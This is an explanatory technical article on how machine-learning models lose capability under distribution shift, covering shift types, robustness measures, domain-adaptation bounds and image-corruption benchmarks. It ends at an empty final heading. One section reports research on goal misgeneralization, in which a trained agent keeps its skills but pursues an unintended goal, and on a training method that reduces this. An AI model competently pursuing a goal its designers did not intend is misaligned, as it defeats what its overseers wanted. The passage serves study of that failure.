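# Robustness of learned capabilities to distribution shift between training and deployment data

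## What distribution shift is and how its effect is measured

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. Statisticians treat the training data as a finite sample from a probability distribution, which determines how often each kind of input appears and which answer goes with it. The inputs a model receives after deployment come from the deployment distribution, which may include data from other hospitals, other cameras or next year's customers. Test data are called in-distribution (ID) if they come from the training distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from any other.

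Developers usually judge a model by its score on a held-out test set, which consists of examples set aside at random before training. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the model with the lowest average error on the training examples. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that this average approaches the true expected error as the number of examples grows, provided that the training and test examples come from the same distribution. A held-out set can therefore expose a model that has merely memorized its training examples, but not one that relies on a quirk of the data source, because randomly selected held-out examples have the same quirk.

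*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture and the detector had learned to recognize that texture. The chapter also describes a startup with a blood test for a disease of older men, which took its sick samples from patients and its healthy ones from university students. A classifier could easily tell these two groups apart by age, diet and hormone levels alone.

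Even models trained the same way can score almost equally on held-out data but differ under distribution shift. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, fifty times on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. The fifty copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Among the copies, held-out accuracy was a weak predictor of accuracy on the pixelated photographs. The training data did not determine which of many equally good models training would produce, so the result depended on the seed.

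### Kinds of shift

Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, but not $P(y \mid x)$, the probability that $y is the correct answer for input $x$. The textbook's example is a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then receives cartoons, in which a cat should still be labeled "cat".

Label shift changes the frequencies of the answers, $P(y)$, while the distribution of inputs for each answer, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which many more patients have the disease but it looks the same as before. Such a shift can greatly change the probability that a patient with a given finding has the disease. Suppose a finding appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. If 5% of all patients have pneumonia, a patient with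 the finding has about a 30% chance of having it. If an outbreak raises the share to 30%, that chance rises to about 77%.

Under concept shift, the relation between input and answer itself changes. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of soft drinks, whose name varies across the United States, so the right word for the same drink depends on where the speaker lives. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that after 2020, radiologists might label certain cloudy patterns in a chest X-ray as COVID-19 pneumonia where they had earlier written bacterial pneumonia. Using a model can also cause concept shift. If a bank finds that borrowers in Oxford shoes repay more often and starts lending on that basis, applicants will soon all wear Oxfords, and the shoes will no longer predict repayment.

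Papers use these terms differently. Tamang and colleagues count any change in $P(y \mid x)$ as concept shift, including the arrival of a class absent from training, such as a fox shown to a cat-and-dog classifier. Taken literally, their definition would also cover the pneumonia outbreak. The outbreak and the relabelling are worth separating because they need different repairs. Estimating the new frequencies may be enough for the outbreak, but after a relabelling someone has to collect new labels. Concept shift is also the hardest to notice. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped, for example, the pictures would look exactly as before. Any guarantee about shifted data therefore has to assume something about the kind of change, as the next section, on theory, shows.

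### Degraded inputs and differently sampled inputs

A more practical way to divide the experiments is by whether the inputs are degraded or sampled differently. Degraded inputs show the same scene, but the picture is blurred, noisy or partly missing. Differently sampled inputs are recorded well but come from other places, people or equipment, or contain the same cases in other proportions. ImageNet-C, which applies artificial damage to ImageNet's own test photographs, is an example of the first kind. ObjectNet is an example of the second, with crowdsourced images of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

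Severe blur destroys information that no model can reliably recover. A chair lying on its side is as visible as an upright one, so an error there suggests a problem with what the model learned. Both kinds of change can greatly reduce accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues found that their ResNet-50 copies averaged 10.0% accuracy under the strongest motion blur and 25.9% on ObjectNet. The ObjectNet figure is not strictly comparable with the 75.9% on the full ImageNet test set, because the two datasets share only 113 classes. The effect of corruption also depends on its type as well as its severity setting, and the copies still classified 60.7% of images correctly under the strongest brightness change.

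For degraded images there is a compact mathematical description. Elata, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *InvFusion*, write it in its usual form:

$$y = Hx + n$$

Here $x$ is the clean image as a list of $D$ pixel values, and $y$ now denotes the damaged image, a list of $d$ measurements, rather than a label. $H$ is a matrix with $d$ rows and $D$ columns that describes the systematic part of the damage. For blur, each row of $H$ averages a neighbourhood of pixels. For missing regions, $H$ keeps only some pixels. For a low-resolution image, $H$ blurs and then keeps only some of the resulting pixels, so $d$ is smaller than $D$. When the only damage is noise, $H$ leaves the image unchanged. The term $n$ is random noise, usually Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_n$.

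Image restoration means recovering $x$ from $y$. The task is non-blind when the restorer is given $H$ as well as $y$, and blind when it must infer the damage from $y$ alone, which is usually harder. In the equation, a shift between training and deployment can appear as a different blur (a change in $H$), stronger noise (a change in $\sigma_n$) or different image content (a change in the distribution of $x$). An experimenter can change any one of these, hold the others fixed and compare the output with the known original, which few other fields allow.

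Real photographs fit the equation less well. *Proxies for Distortion and Consistency with Applications for Real-World Image Restoration* (2025) gives a common recipe for imitating damaged photographs of faces: blur the image, shrink it, add noise, then compress it as a JPEG. JPEG compression rounds values off, which no fixed matrix can reproduce. The process that damaged a particular photograph is typically unknown, so the recipe is a guess at the damage found in deployment data.

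### Measuring the loss

The simplest measure is the absolute drop, which is accuracy on familiar data minus accuracy on shifted data, in percentage points. The relative drop is the absolute drop divided by accuracy on familiar data. A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 60% has an absolute drop of 30 points and a relative drop of one third.

Restoration needs a score for closeness rather than correctness, and the usual one is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

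$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} (\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the restored image, MSE is the mean squared error per pixel, and MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, which is 255 in ordinary 8-bit images. Higher values are better. Because the scale is logarithmic, a loss of 3 dB means about twice the squared error, whatever the starting value. For example, a drop from 30 dB to 27 dB raises the typical error from about 8 brightness levels out of 255 to about 11.

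PSNR measures how close a restored image is to the original, which can differ from how realistic it looks. Averaging all the originals that could have produced the damaged image gives the lowest squared error, but an average of sharp pictures tends to be blurry. Elata and colleagues tested their diffusion network on small, motion-blurred pictures of faces. It scored 22.59 dB when used to generate one plausible original and 24.74 dB when used to approximate the average. A 2 dB gap between two methods may therefore reflect what each was designed to do, and the safest comparison is between one method's scores on familiar images and its scores on shifted ones.

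If a model attaches a probability to each answer, its calibration can also be measured, meaning how well its confidence matches the rate of correct answers. For example, about 80% of the scans to which a calibrated model assigns an 80% chance of disease show disease. Shift can ruin calibration without changing how well the model ranks patients. In the outbreak above, a model calibrated beforehand would still assign a 30% chance of disease to patients whose actual chance had risen to 77%. D'Amour and colleagues found a less predictable failure in classifiers for diabetic eye disease. Two classifiers that differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth, and no test on the first four would have shown which classifier to prefer.

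The drop is the most quoted of these measures, and by itself it misleads. Set a model that falls from 90% to 60% beside one that falls from 70% to 60%. By absolute drop the second is three times as robust, yet on shifted data the two are equally good, and on familiar data the first is far better. (Effective robustness, which the section "Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on new data?" explains, is one way to correct for the starting point.)

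*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this problem. The task is trajectory prediction for self-driving cars, which means forecasting where the road users in a scene will go next from their recent movements and a map. The benchmark divides about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes into training and test data in three ways, each with its own controlled difference. EgoSafeShift holds out the 15% of scenes most critical for safety, and Environments holds out unusual road layouts. BackgroundAgents takes the 15% of scenes with the most road users irrelevant to the car's decisions and removes those road users. A random division provides a comparison without shift.

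Each model then gets two scores. Quality compares its errors with those of a naive predictor, which receives only the car's own past path, without the map or the other road users. Stability compares its errors with the same model's errors under the random division. Both are ratios in which higher is better, and both combine the results on familiar and on shifted scenes over five error measures. Averaging the published scores over the three shifts gives:

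| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive predictor | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The model least affected by distribution shift can also be the least accurate. On EgoSafeShift, the naive predictor's error at the end of the forecast grew by only 3% between familiar and safety-critical scenes, from 10.96 to 11.29 metres, while Wayformer's grew by 11%, from 2.11 to 2.36 metres. Relative changes in collision rate can mislead in the same way. AutoBot's predicted paths came too close to another road user in 2.2% of familiar scenes and 3.2% of safety-critical ones. That rise of about 45% was the steepest of any model, but Wayformer's rate on the safety-critical scenes was higher, at 6.6%.

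Stability has its own weakness: as in any benchmark, a change in score mixes the effect of unfamiliarity with the difficulty of the new cases. The naive predictor scored 1.19 on Environments, well above 1, most likely because the held-out roads there are mostly long and straight, so a car's past path is a good guide to its future. Navarro and colleagues also trained each model only once per division, and attribute the differences they report to the shift. The experiment with fifty seeds makes that hard to accept for small differences, such as 0.97 against 0.99.

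### Lost capability and misdirected capability

A low score on shifted data does not show why a system failed, and the reason matters a good deal when the system chooses actions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes capability misgeneralization, in which the system acts incompetently on new data, from goal misgeneralization, in which it competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

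In the standard demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used rewards to train an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged everything and ran to the end, but generally ignored the coin. It had kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal. They counted the runs in which the agent died or got stuck separately from those in which it reached the end without the coin, to distinguish a loss of skill from pursuit of the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the second count.

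Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that an agent can pursue the wrong goal on every level and still count as near-optimal if the levels that separate the two goals are rare enough. This is possible because training only approximately maximizes average reward, and failures on such rare levels can fall within its margin of error. They propose repeatedly choosing the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. In simple grid worlds, this made the failure less common but did not always prevent it.

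The remedies for the two failures can conflict. Giving an agent a better model of its surroundings should reduce incompetence, but an agent with the wrong goal would then pursue that goal more effectively. The two failures are harder to tell apart in classifiers, as Langosco and colleagues concede. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. It is partly a matter of description whether the network had failed to learn about lesions or had become very good at finding ink. The following sections mainly cover lost capability, where a model can no longer do on shifted data what it did on familiar data.

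## What theory can and cannot promise

Covariate shift is the most popular assumption for connecting training data to deployment data. If it holds, labelled training data are sometimes enough to work out how well a model will perform in deployment.

### Reweighting the training data

Write $p(x)$ for the density of training inputs, $q(x)$ for the density of inputs in use, and $\ell(x, y)$ for the model's loss on an input $x$ whose correct answer is $y$. The expected loss in use is

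$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] = \iint q(x)\,P(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y)\,dy\,dx = \iint p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,P(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y)\,dy\,dx = \mathbb{E}_p[w(x)\,\ell], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by $p(x)$. The derivation assumes covariate shift because $P(y \mid x)$ has to be the same in training and deployment. The result is an average over training data with each example weighted by $w(x)$, a method called importance weighting.

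Suppose that 90% of the training photos are sharp and 10% are blurred, and that a classifier gets 5% of the sharp ones and 30% of the blurred ones wrong. Its average error is 7.5%. If half the photos in deployment are blurred, in the same way as the training ones, its error there is 17.5%. This figure can be calculated without labelling any deployment photos, by weighting the error on each type of training photo by that type's share in deployment divided by its share in training. The weights are 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, for sharp photos and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for blurred ones, so the weighted average error is 0.9 × 0.556 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 30% = 2.5% + 15% = 17.5%.

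If the training set has no blurred photos, the weight for a blurred photo is 0.5/0, which is undefined. The sharp half of the new photos still contributes 2.5 points of error, but the blurred half could contribute anything from 0 to 50, so the true error is between 2.5% and 52.5%. Having very few blurred photos makes the estimate imprecise. The estimate of 17.5% has a standard error of about 2.3 points with 900 sharp and 100 blurred photos, but about 7 points with 990 sharp and 10 blurred, because each blurred photo then has a weight of 50.

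In practice $p$ and $q$ are unknown, but a second classifier can estimate their ratio. It learns to distinguish training photos from deployment photos, given equal numbers of each. If $c(x)$ is its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from deployment, then $c(x)/(1-c(x))$ estimates the weight. For a blurred photo, the ideal value of $c$ is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.833, so the weight is about 0.833/0.167, or 5.

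Besides correcting a score, weights can change what a model learns if training minimizes the weighted loss. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that the benefit depends on the model. If no setting of its parameters matches the true relation between inputs and answers, then $q/p$ is the best weight with enough data. If some setting does match, it is best to weight every example equally. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, explains that this true setting minimizes the expected loss at every input, so it also minimizes any weighted average over inputs, and weighting only makes the estimate noisier. With moderate amounts of data, the best weights lie between $q/p$ and equal weights. A large neural network is flexible enough to come close to the true relation wherever it has plenty of data, so weights may change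 it less than they would change a simple model.

### A bound on the error in use

Importance weighting fails without overlap between the two distributions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that requires neither overlap nor covariate shift. They call the training distribution the source and the distribution in use the target, and they consider classifiers with two possible outputs. For every classifier $h$ in a chosen class $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear classifiers,

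$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S, T) + \lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the classifier's error rates on source and target. The other two terms are

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left| P_S[h \neq h'] - P_T[h \neq h'] \right|, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left( \varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h') \right)$$

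Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The divergence $d$ is twice the largest gap between those shares for any pair. It ignores differences between the domains that don't affect such disagreements, and measuring it requires no labels. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that a single classifier in the class can reach. It is large if the two domains need contradictory rules.

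The proof is short. Call $h^*$ the classifier that attains $\lambda$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most $d/2$. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. (A version for finite samples has a further term, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows.)

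The bound can be very loose. In the photo example, the share of blurred photos changes by 40 points, so the rate at which any two classifiers disagree can change by at most 40 points. If the class contains two classifiers that disagree on exactly the blurred photos, the bound is 7.5% + 40% + $\lambda$, which is at least 47.5%, for a classifier whose true error is 17.5%.

Ben-David and colleagues tried the idea on Amazon reviews, using a linear classifier to sort them into positive and negative. They approximated the divergence by training another linear classifier to tell the domains apart, for example book reviews from clothing reviews, and took fewer mistakes to mean a greater distance. With books or DVDs as the source and clothing as the target, the distance alone was well above 1/2, so the bound allowed more error than random guessing would produce. But more distant sources did lead to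 higher error on clothing, so the estimate is useful for choosing between sources even though its absolute value is not informative.

The same analysis also covers how to combine plentiful source data with a few labelled target examples. With figures close to those of the review task, once the learner has about 3,130 labelled target examples, the bound is lowest when it ignores the source data, even if that data is unlimited. With fewer target examples, distant source data can still help.

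The term $\lambda$ is hard to estimate because doing so requires measuring how well some classifier does on the target, which takes target labels. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, anyone with enough of those would have no need to adapt a source classifier. For the reviews, they assumed $\lambda$ was negligible because words of praise are much the same whatever the product. That assumption is reasonable, but unlabelled data cannot confirm it. In the earlier example of swapped "cat" and "dog" labels, the divergence would be zero, but every classifier would be right on the target exactly where it was wrong on the source, so $\lambda$ would be 1.

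The bound has inspired methods that train a network to remove from its internal representation whatever distinguishes source from target. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that this can lower the divergence but raise $\lambda$ if the removed information also helps predict the answer.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee low target error without assuming that both the divergence and $\lambda$ are small, even if covariate shift holds and however many labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples it has. The bound's dependence on these two quantities is therefore not just the result of a naive way of learning.

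One of their examples places the inputs at closely spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points form the source and are all labelled 0, while the even-numbered points form the target and are all labelled 1. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both, so no point changes its label. The classifiers are cut-offs, which output 1 below some value and 0 above it. Any two cut-offs disagree only on the interval between them, which contains nearly the same share of the source points as of the target points, so the divergence is tiny. Yet a cut-off fitted to the source is wrong on almost every target input.

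No other algorithm can do better in general. Suppose the even points could be labelled all 1 or all 0. The algorithm receives the same labelled source data and unlabelled target data in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. The error rates of its classifier in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. A similar construction shows that covariate shift and a small $\lambda$ do not guarantee low target error when the divergence is large. By the earlier bound, a small divergence and a small $\lambda$ are together enough for a guarantee, and assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing.

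The same paper shows that importance weighting can backfire. In a version of its example with round numbers, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 below 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 again above 0.9. A classifier that predicts 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it does best with a cut-off of 0.7, which gives 10% error. Suppose all deployment inputs lie above 0.9. If their label is still 1, the trained classifier gets every one wrong, and weighting fixes this by moving the cut-off to 1. If their label has changed to 0, the trained classifier gets every one right, and weighting makes it get every one wrong. Only the first case is covariate shift, but the algorithm receives the same data in both.

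These are worst-case results, which allow neighbouring points to have opposite labels, and most models don't face data like that. Stronger assumptions help, but only to a degree. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This is discouraging for images, which have a vast number of possible inputs, but most of the required examples can be unlabelled ones from the target, which are usually easy to collect.

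Another assumption is that the domains are a random sample, for instance that the training hospitals and the next hospital all come from one population. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) uses this assumption to bound the average error on new domains. With five training hospitals and 90% confidence, however, one term of the bound is already about 1.8, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. Zhao describes a more modest aim called testable learning, in which an algorithm receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and must either output a classifier with low error on the target or reject the target data as too different.

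### A denoiser with a single setting

For one very simple case of image restoration, the cost of a shift can be calculated exactly. In the notation of the previous section, $y$ is again the damaged observation, and the damage is pure noise, so $y = x + n$. Let each value of $x$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the independent noise have mean 0 and variance $N$. The restorer multiplies the observation by a fixed number $a$, giving $\hat{x} = ay$. Its mean squared error is

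$$\mathbb{E}[(ay - x)^2] = (1-a)^2 + a^2 N$$

The first part is signal that the restorer removed, and the second is noise that it let through. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best multiplier, $a = 1/(1+N)$, and the lowest error, $N/(1+N)$. Training on a mix of noise levels is equivalent to training at their average, because the error for a fixed $a$ is linear in $N$. For an equal mix of 0.01 and 1, that average is 0.505.

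| Noise variance in training | Multiplier $a$ | Error at $N = 0.01$ | Error at $N = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Equal mix of both | 0.664 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Best possible at each level | | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The two mismatched restorers fail differently. The one trained on light noise passes nearly everything through, so its error grows roughly in proportion to the noise, without limit. At $N = 10$ its error is 9.8, while an output of zero everywhere would have an error of 1. The one trained on heavy noise halves every value, so its error never falls below 0.25, even on clean input. Which restorer does worse depends on the measure. The one trained on light noise has the larger excess in squared error, 0.48 against 0.24. But in decibels, the scale of PSNR, it loses only 2.9 dB relative to the best possible, while the other loses 14.1 dB.

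Training on both noise levels avoids the largest errors at each level but doesn't reach the lowest error at either. The error is about 12 times the lowest possible on light noise and about 11% above the lowest possible on heavy noise. Other proportions, or importance weights, would move $a$ between 0.5 and 0.99, lowering one error and raising the other. This is Shimodaira's first case, because no single multiplier is right for both noise levels and the fit therefore depends on how much weight each level gets.

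A more flexible restorer can avoid the trade-off if the input reveals the noise level. Suppose that 10,000 independent Gaussian values share the same $N$. The average of $y^2$ over them, $s$, is close to $1 + N$, with a standard error of about 1.4% of its value. Noise of 0.01 gives an $s$ of about 1.01 and noise of 1 gives about 2, so the two are easy to tell apart. A restorer that sets $a = 1/s$ comes within about 2% of the lowest possible error on light noise, and closer still on heavy noise. A neural network can learn such a rule from examples, and if it does, handling a wide range of noise levels need not add much error. "Why restoration networks fail on damage they were not trained on" covers whether real restoration networks learn such a rule.

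But the adaptive rule infers the noise from the total variance, so it relies on the signal's variance staying at 1. If the signal's variance doubles while the noise remains at 0.01, $s$ is about 2.01, and the rule attributes the extra variance to noise. It then halves an almost clean input, which gives an error of about 0.51, compared with 0.01 for the fixed multiplier of 0.990. A restorer that is more robust to a change in the damage can therefore be less robust to a change in the content.

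### Outside the training range

All of this assumed that the rule $a = 1/s$ holds at any noise level, but a network trained on noise between 0 and 1 was trained only on values of $s$ between 1 and 2. Its behavior outside that range depends on its architecture as well as its data. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network's output is made of linear pieces. Along any straight path away from the origin, each unit switches on or off only finitely many times, and after the last switch the output is exactly a straight line.

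In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that the outputs of trained feed-forward ReLU networks quickly approach straight lines as inputs move outside the training data. These networks can therefore continue a linear relation correctly if the training data cover enough directions, but they get most curved relations wrong.

In the denoising example, the relation is curved. Suppose a network has learned $a = 1/s$ perfectly up to $s = 2$ and then continues in a straight line with the slope at that point, −1/4. At a noise variance of 3, its multiplier reaches 0 and it outputs a blank. At 10, the multiplier is −1.75, so the network inverts and amplifies its input, and its error is about 38 when 0.91 is achievable. If the network received $1/s$ as its input instead of $s$, it would only need to learn a straight line, and extending that line would give the correct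 multiplier. Xu and colleagues argue more generally that networks extrapolate well when their designers have built the necessary nonlinearities into the architecture or the inputs.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that the outputs of image networks often drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. They saw this across eight datasets, which included corrupted photographs and drawings. The constant was close to the best guess one could make from the training answers without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in training. They think this happens because the network's internal signals tend to be weaker on unfamiliar inputs, so the fixed constants in its layers largely determine the output. A classifier that behaves this way loses its skill on these inputs, but it also becomes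 less confident, and a system can use that low confidence as a cue to abstain.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of departure from the training data. Xu and colleagues study inputs whose values grow without limit, whereas a blurred photograph has pixel values in the ordinary range and is unfamiliar only in its pattern.

In the denoising example, at a noise variance of 10, the straight line has an error of 38, while the best constant guess for the signal, which is 0, has an error of 1. The effect of drifting towards a constant also depends on the denoiser's design. Some denoisers estimate the noise and subtract it from the input. If that estimate drifts to its own best constant, which is also 0, the denoiser returns the noisy input unchanged, with an error of 10.

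Neither result is strong enough to predict the outcome in such a case. Xu and colleagues prove theirs for an idealization of very wide networks, whose weights barely move during training. Kang and colleagues analyse a simplified type of ReLU network, and beyond that analysis they report a tendency with exceptions. Experiments are needed to show how far from the training data either pattern begins, and which one a particular restoration network follows when the noise exceeds its training range.

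## Tests that alter the input: image classifiers and robots

Experimenters can measure how a shift affects a model by creating the shift themselves. They alter test inputs with known answers by a set amount, then compare the same model's scores before and after. Blurring a photo of a dog, for example, changes the input but not the correct label. This produces covariate shift, as long as the alteration doesn't remove the information the answer depends on.

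Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It applies 15 types of damage to ImageNet's test photographs. Three are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four are blur (defocus, glass, motion and zoom), four imitate weather or light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type has five severities, which makes 75 damaged copies of the test set. The same paper introduced smaller versions, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, made from two collections of tiny photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

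Some types are much harder than others, as the ResNet-50 results in the first section showed. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a classifier's errors on each type by those of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. Write $E_s^f$ for the error rate of classifier $f$ at severity $s$ of one type of damage, and $E_0^f$ for its error rate on undamaged photographs. The corruption error (CE) and the relative corruption error are

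$$\text{CE} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_s^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_s^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \text{relative CE} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_s^f - E_0^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_s^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_0^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

Lower is better for both CE and relative CE, and averaging each over the corruption types gives a single figure. Suppose noise raises AlexNet's error from 45% to an average of 85%, and a newer classifier's from 25% to 65%. The newer classifier has a CE of 65/85, or about 0.76, but a relative CE of 40/40, or 1. Noise increases both classifiers' error by the same amount, so the newer one makes fewer mistakes on noisy photographs only because it makes fewer on clean ones.

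In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative corruption error, a measure of how much a classifier's error rises when its input images are corrupted, had hardly changed between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNets that followed it.

### Gradual changes and newer classifiers

Snow computed and laid over a photograph doesn't look much like a scene covered in snow, so Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator in *CNS-Bench* to make more realistic changes. The benchmark has 14 changes, of which eight are styles, such as cartoon or painting, and six are weather. For each change and each of 100 ImageNet classes, they trained a small add-on to the generator's weights. Scaling up a snow add-on, for example, adds more snow while mostly preserving the rest of the picture. A filter removes pictures that no longer show the object, but in a user study about 1% of the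 remaining pictures still had this fault.

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers at five severities and found that their ranking can depend on the severity. In the painting style, a standard vision transformer (ViT) did better than the other designs when the change was slight but worse when it was strong. They also recorded the severity at which a classifier first got each picture wrong. These failures accumulated gradually under snow, but in the cartoon style most came at about the same severity, possibly because classifiers switched to ImageNet's "comic book" class. An average over severities would not show the change in ranking or the severity at which failures occurred.

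The same network can be much more or less robust depending on how it was trained. A ViT trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet had an average relative CE of 0.926, compared with 0.610 with a more modern training recipe and 0.636 when it was first trained on unlabelled images. Dünkel and colleagues also conclude that visual state-space models, a newer family, are more robust than transformers. Their evidence is one model that scored 0.574, and its lead over the best-trained transformer of similar size is small compared with the effect of the training recipe.

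Vision foundation models, which are trained on very large image collections for general use, also lose accuracy when images are damaged, though they lose less in the available tests. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of damage at a range of strengths. Glass blur lowered the ImageNet accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP, used zero-shot (without training on ImageNet examples), by 9.4 points, from 68.4% to 59.0%. Defocus blur lowered it by 8.3 points and a change of contrast by only 1.1. A classifier built on Meta's DINO v2 fell from 86.6% to 82.9% under glass blur. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the DINO v2 model was also larger and its classifier was trained on ImageNet labels.

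These losses are averaged over the strengths, so they are not comparable with results at ImageNet-C's highest severity. CLIP also learned from 400 million captioned images, which probably included many blurred and compressed ones. "Experiments that change the training data" discusses this problem using LAION-C, a test built from less familiar kinds of damage.

Liu and colleagues also looked for a way to predict the loss of accuracy. A foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They computed the embeddings of several damaged versions of an image and measured the radius of the smallest ball that contains them all. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the radius grew, so after fitting that line on labelled images, they could use the radius to predict accuracy on other images without labelling them.

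Predicting a network's performance on damaged images is harder without any examples of them. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained many small networks on CIFAR-10 and computed quantities that might predict their performance, such as how quickly the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. A quantity that ranked the networks well by their performance on clean test images did not reliably do so on damaged ones. The most useful quantities also varied with the architecture. Nakai and colleagues warn that a network can score well on their target, training accuracy minus accuracy on damaged images, even when both accuracies are low.

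### What training on damage buys

The obvious remedy is to put damaged images into the training set. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different shares of damaged images, repeating each setting ten times. The damage was Gaussian noise, blur, or salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random pixels to their lowest or highest value.

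With 20% of pixels replaced in this way, a network trained on clean images classified only about 25% of test images correctly. Adding the same noise to 10–20% of the training images raised accuracy on noisy images to about 91%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 91%. Training on blurred images raised accuracy on strongly blurred ones from about 20% to above 80%, though using many of them noticeably reduced accuracy on clean images. Most of the benefit came from the first 5–10% of damaged images.

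Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tested each network only on clean images and on the damage it had trained on, so their results don't show how the networks handle other damage. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues had studied that in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), and found that networks trained on one type of distortion did better than people on that type but very poorly on others. For instance, training on salt-and-pepper noise did not protect against uniform noise, or vice versa. A network can apparently learn a correction for one specific kind of noise, much as the adaptive denoiser in the previous section learned a rule that worked only while the signal's variance stayed the same.

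### Confidence under damage

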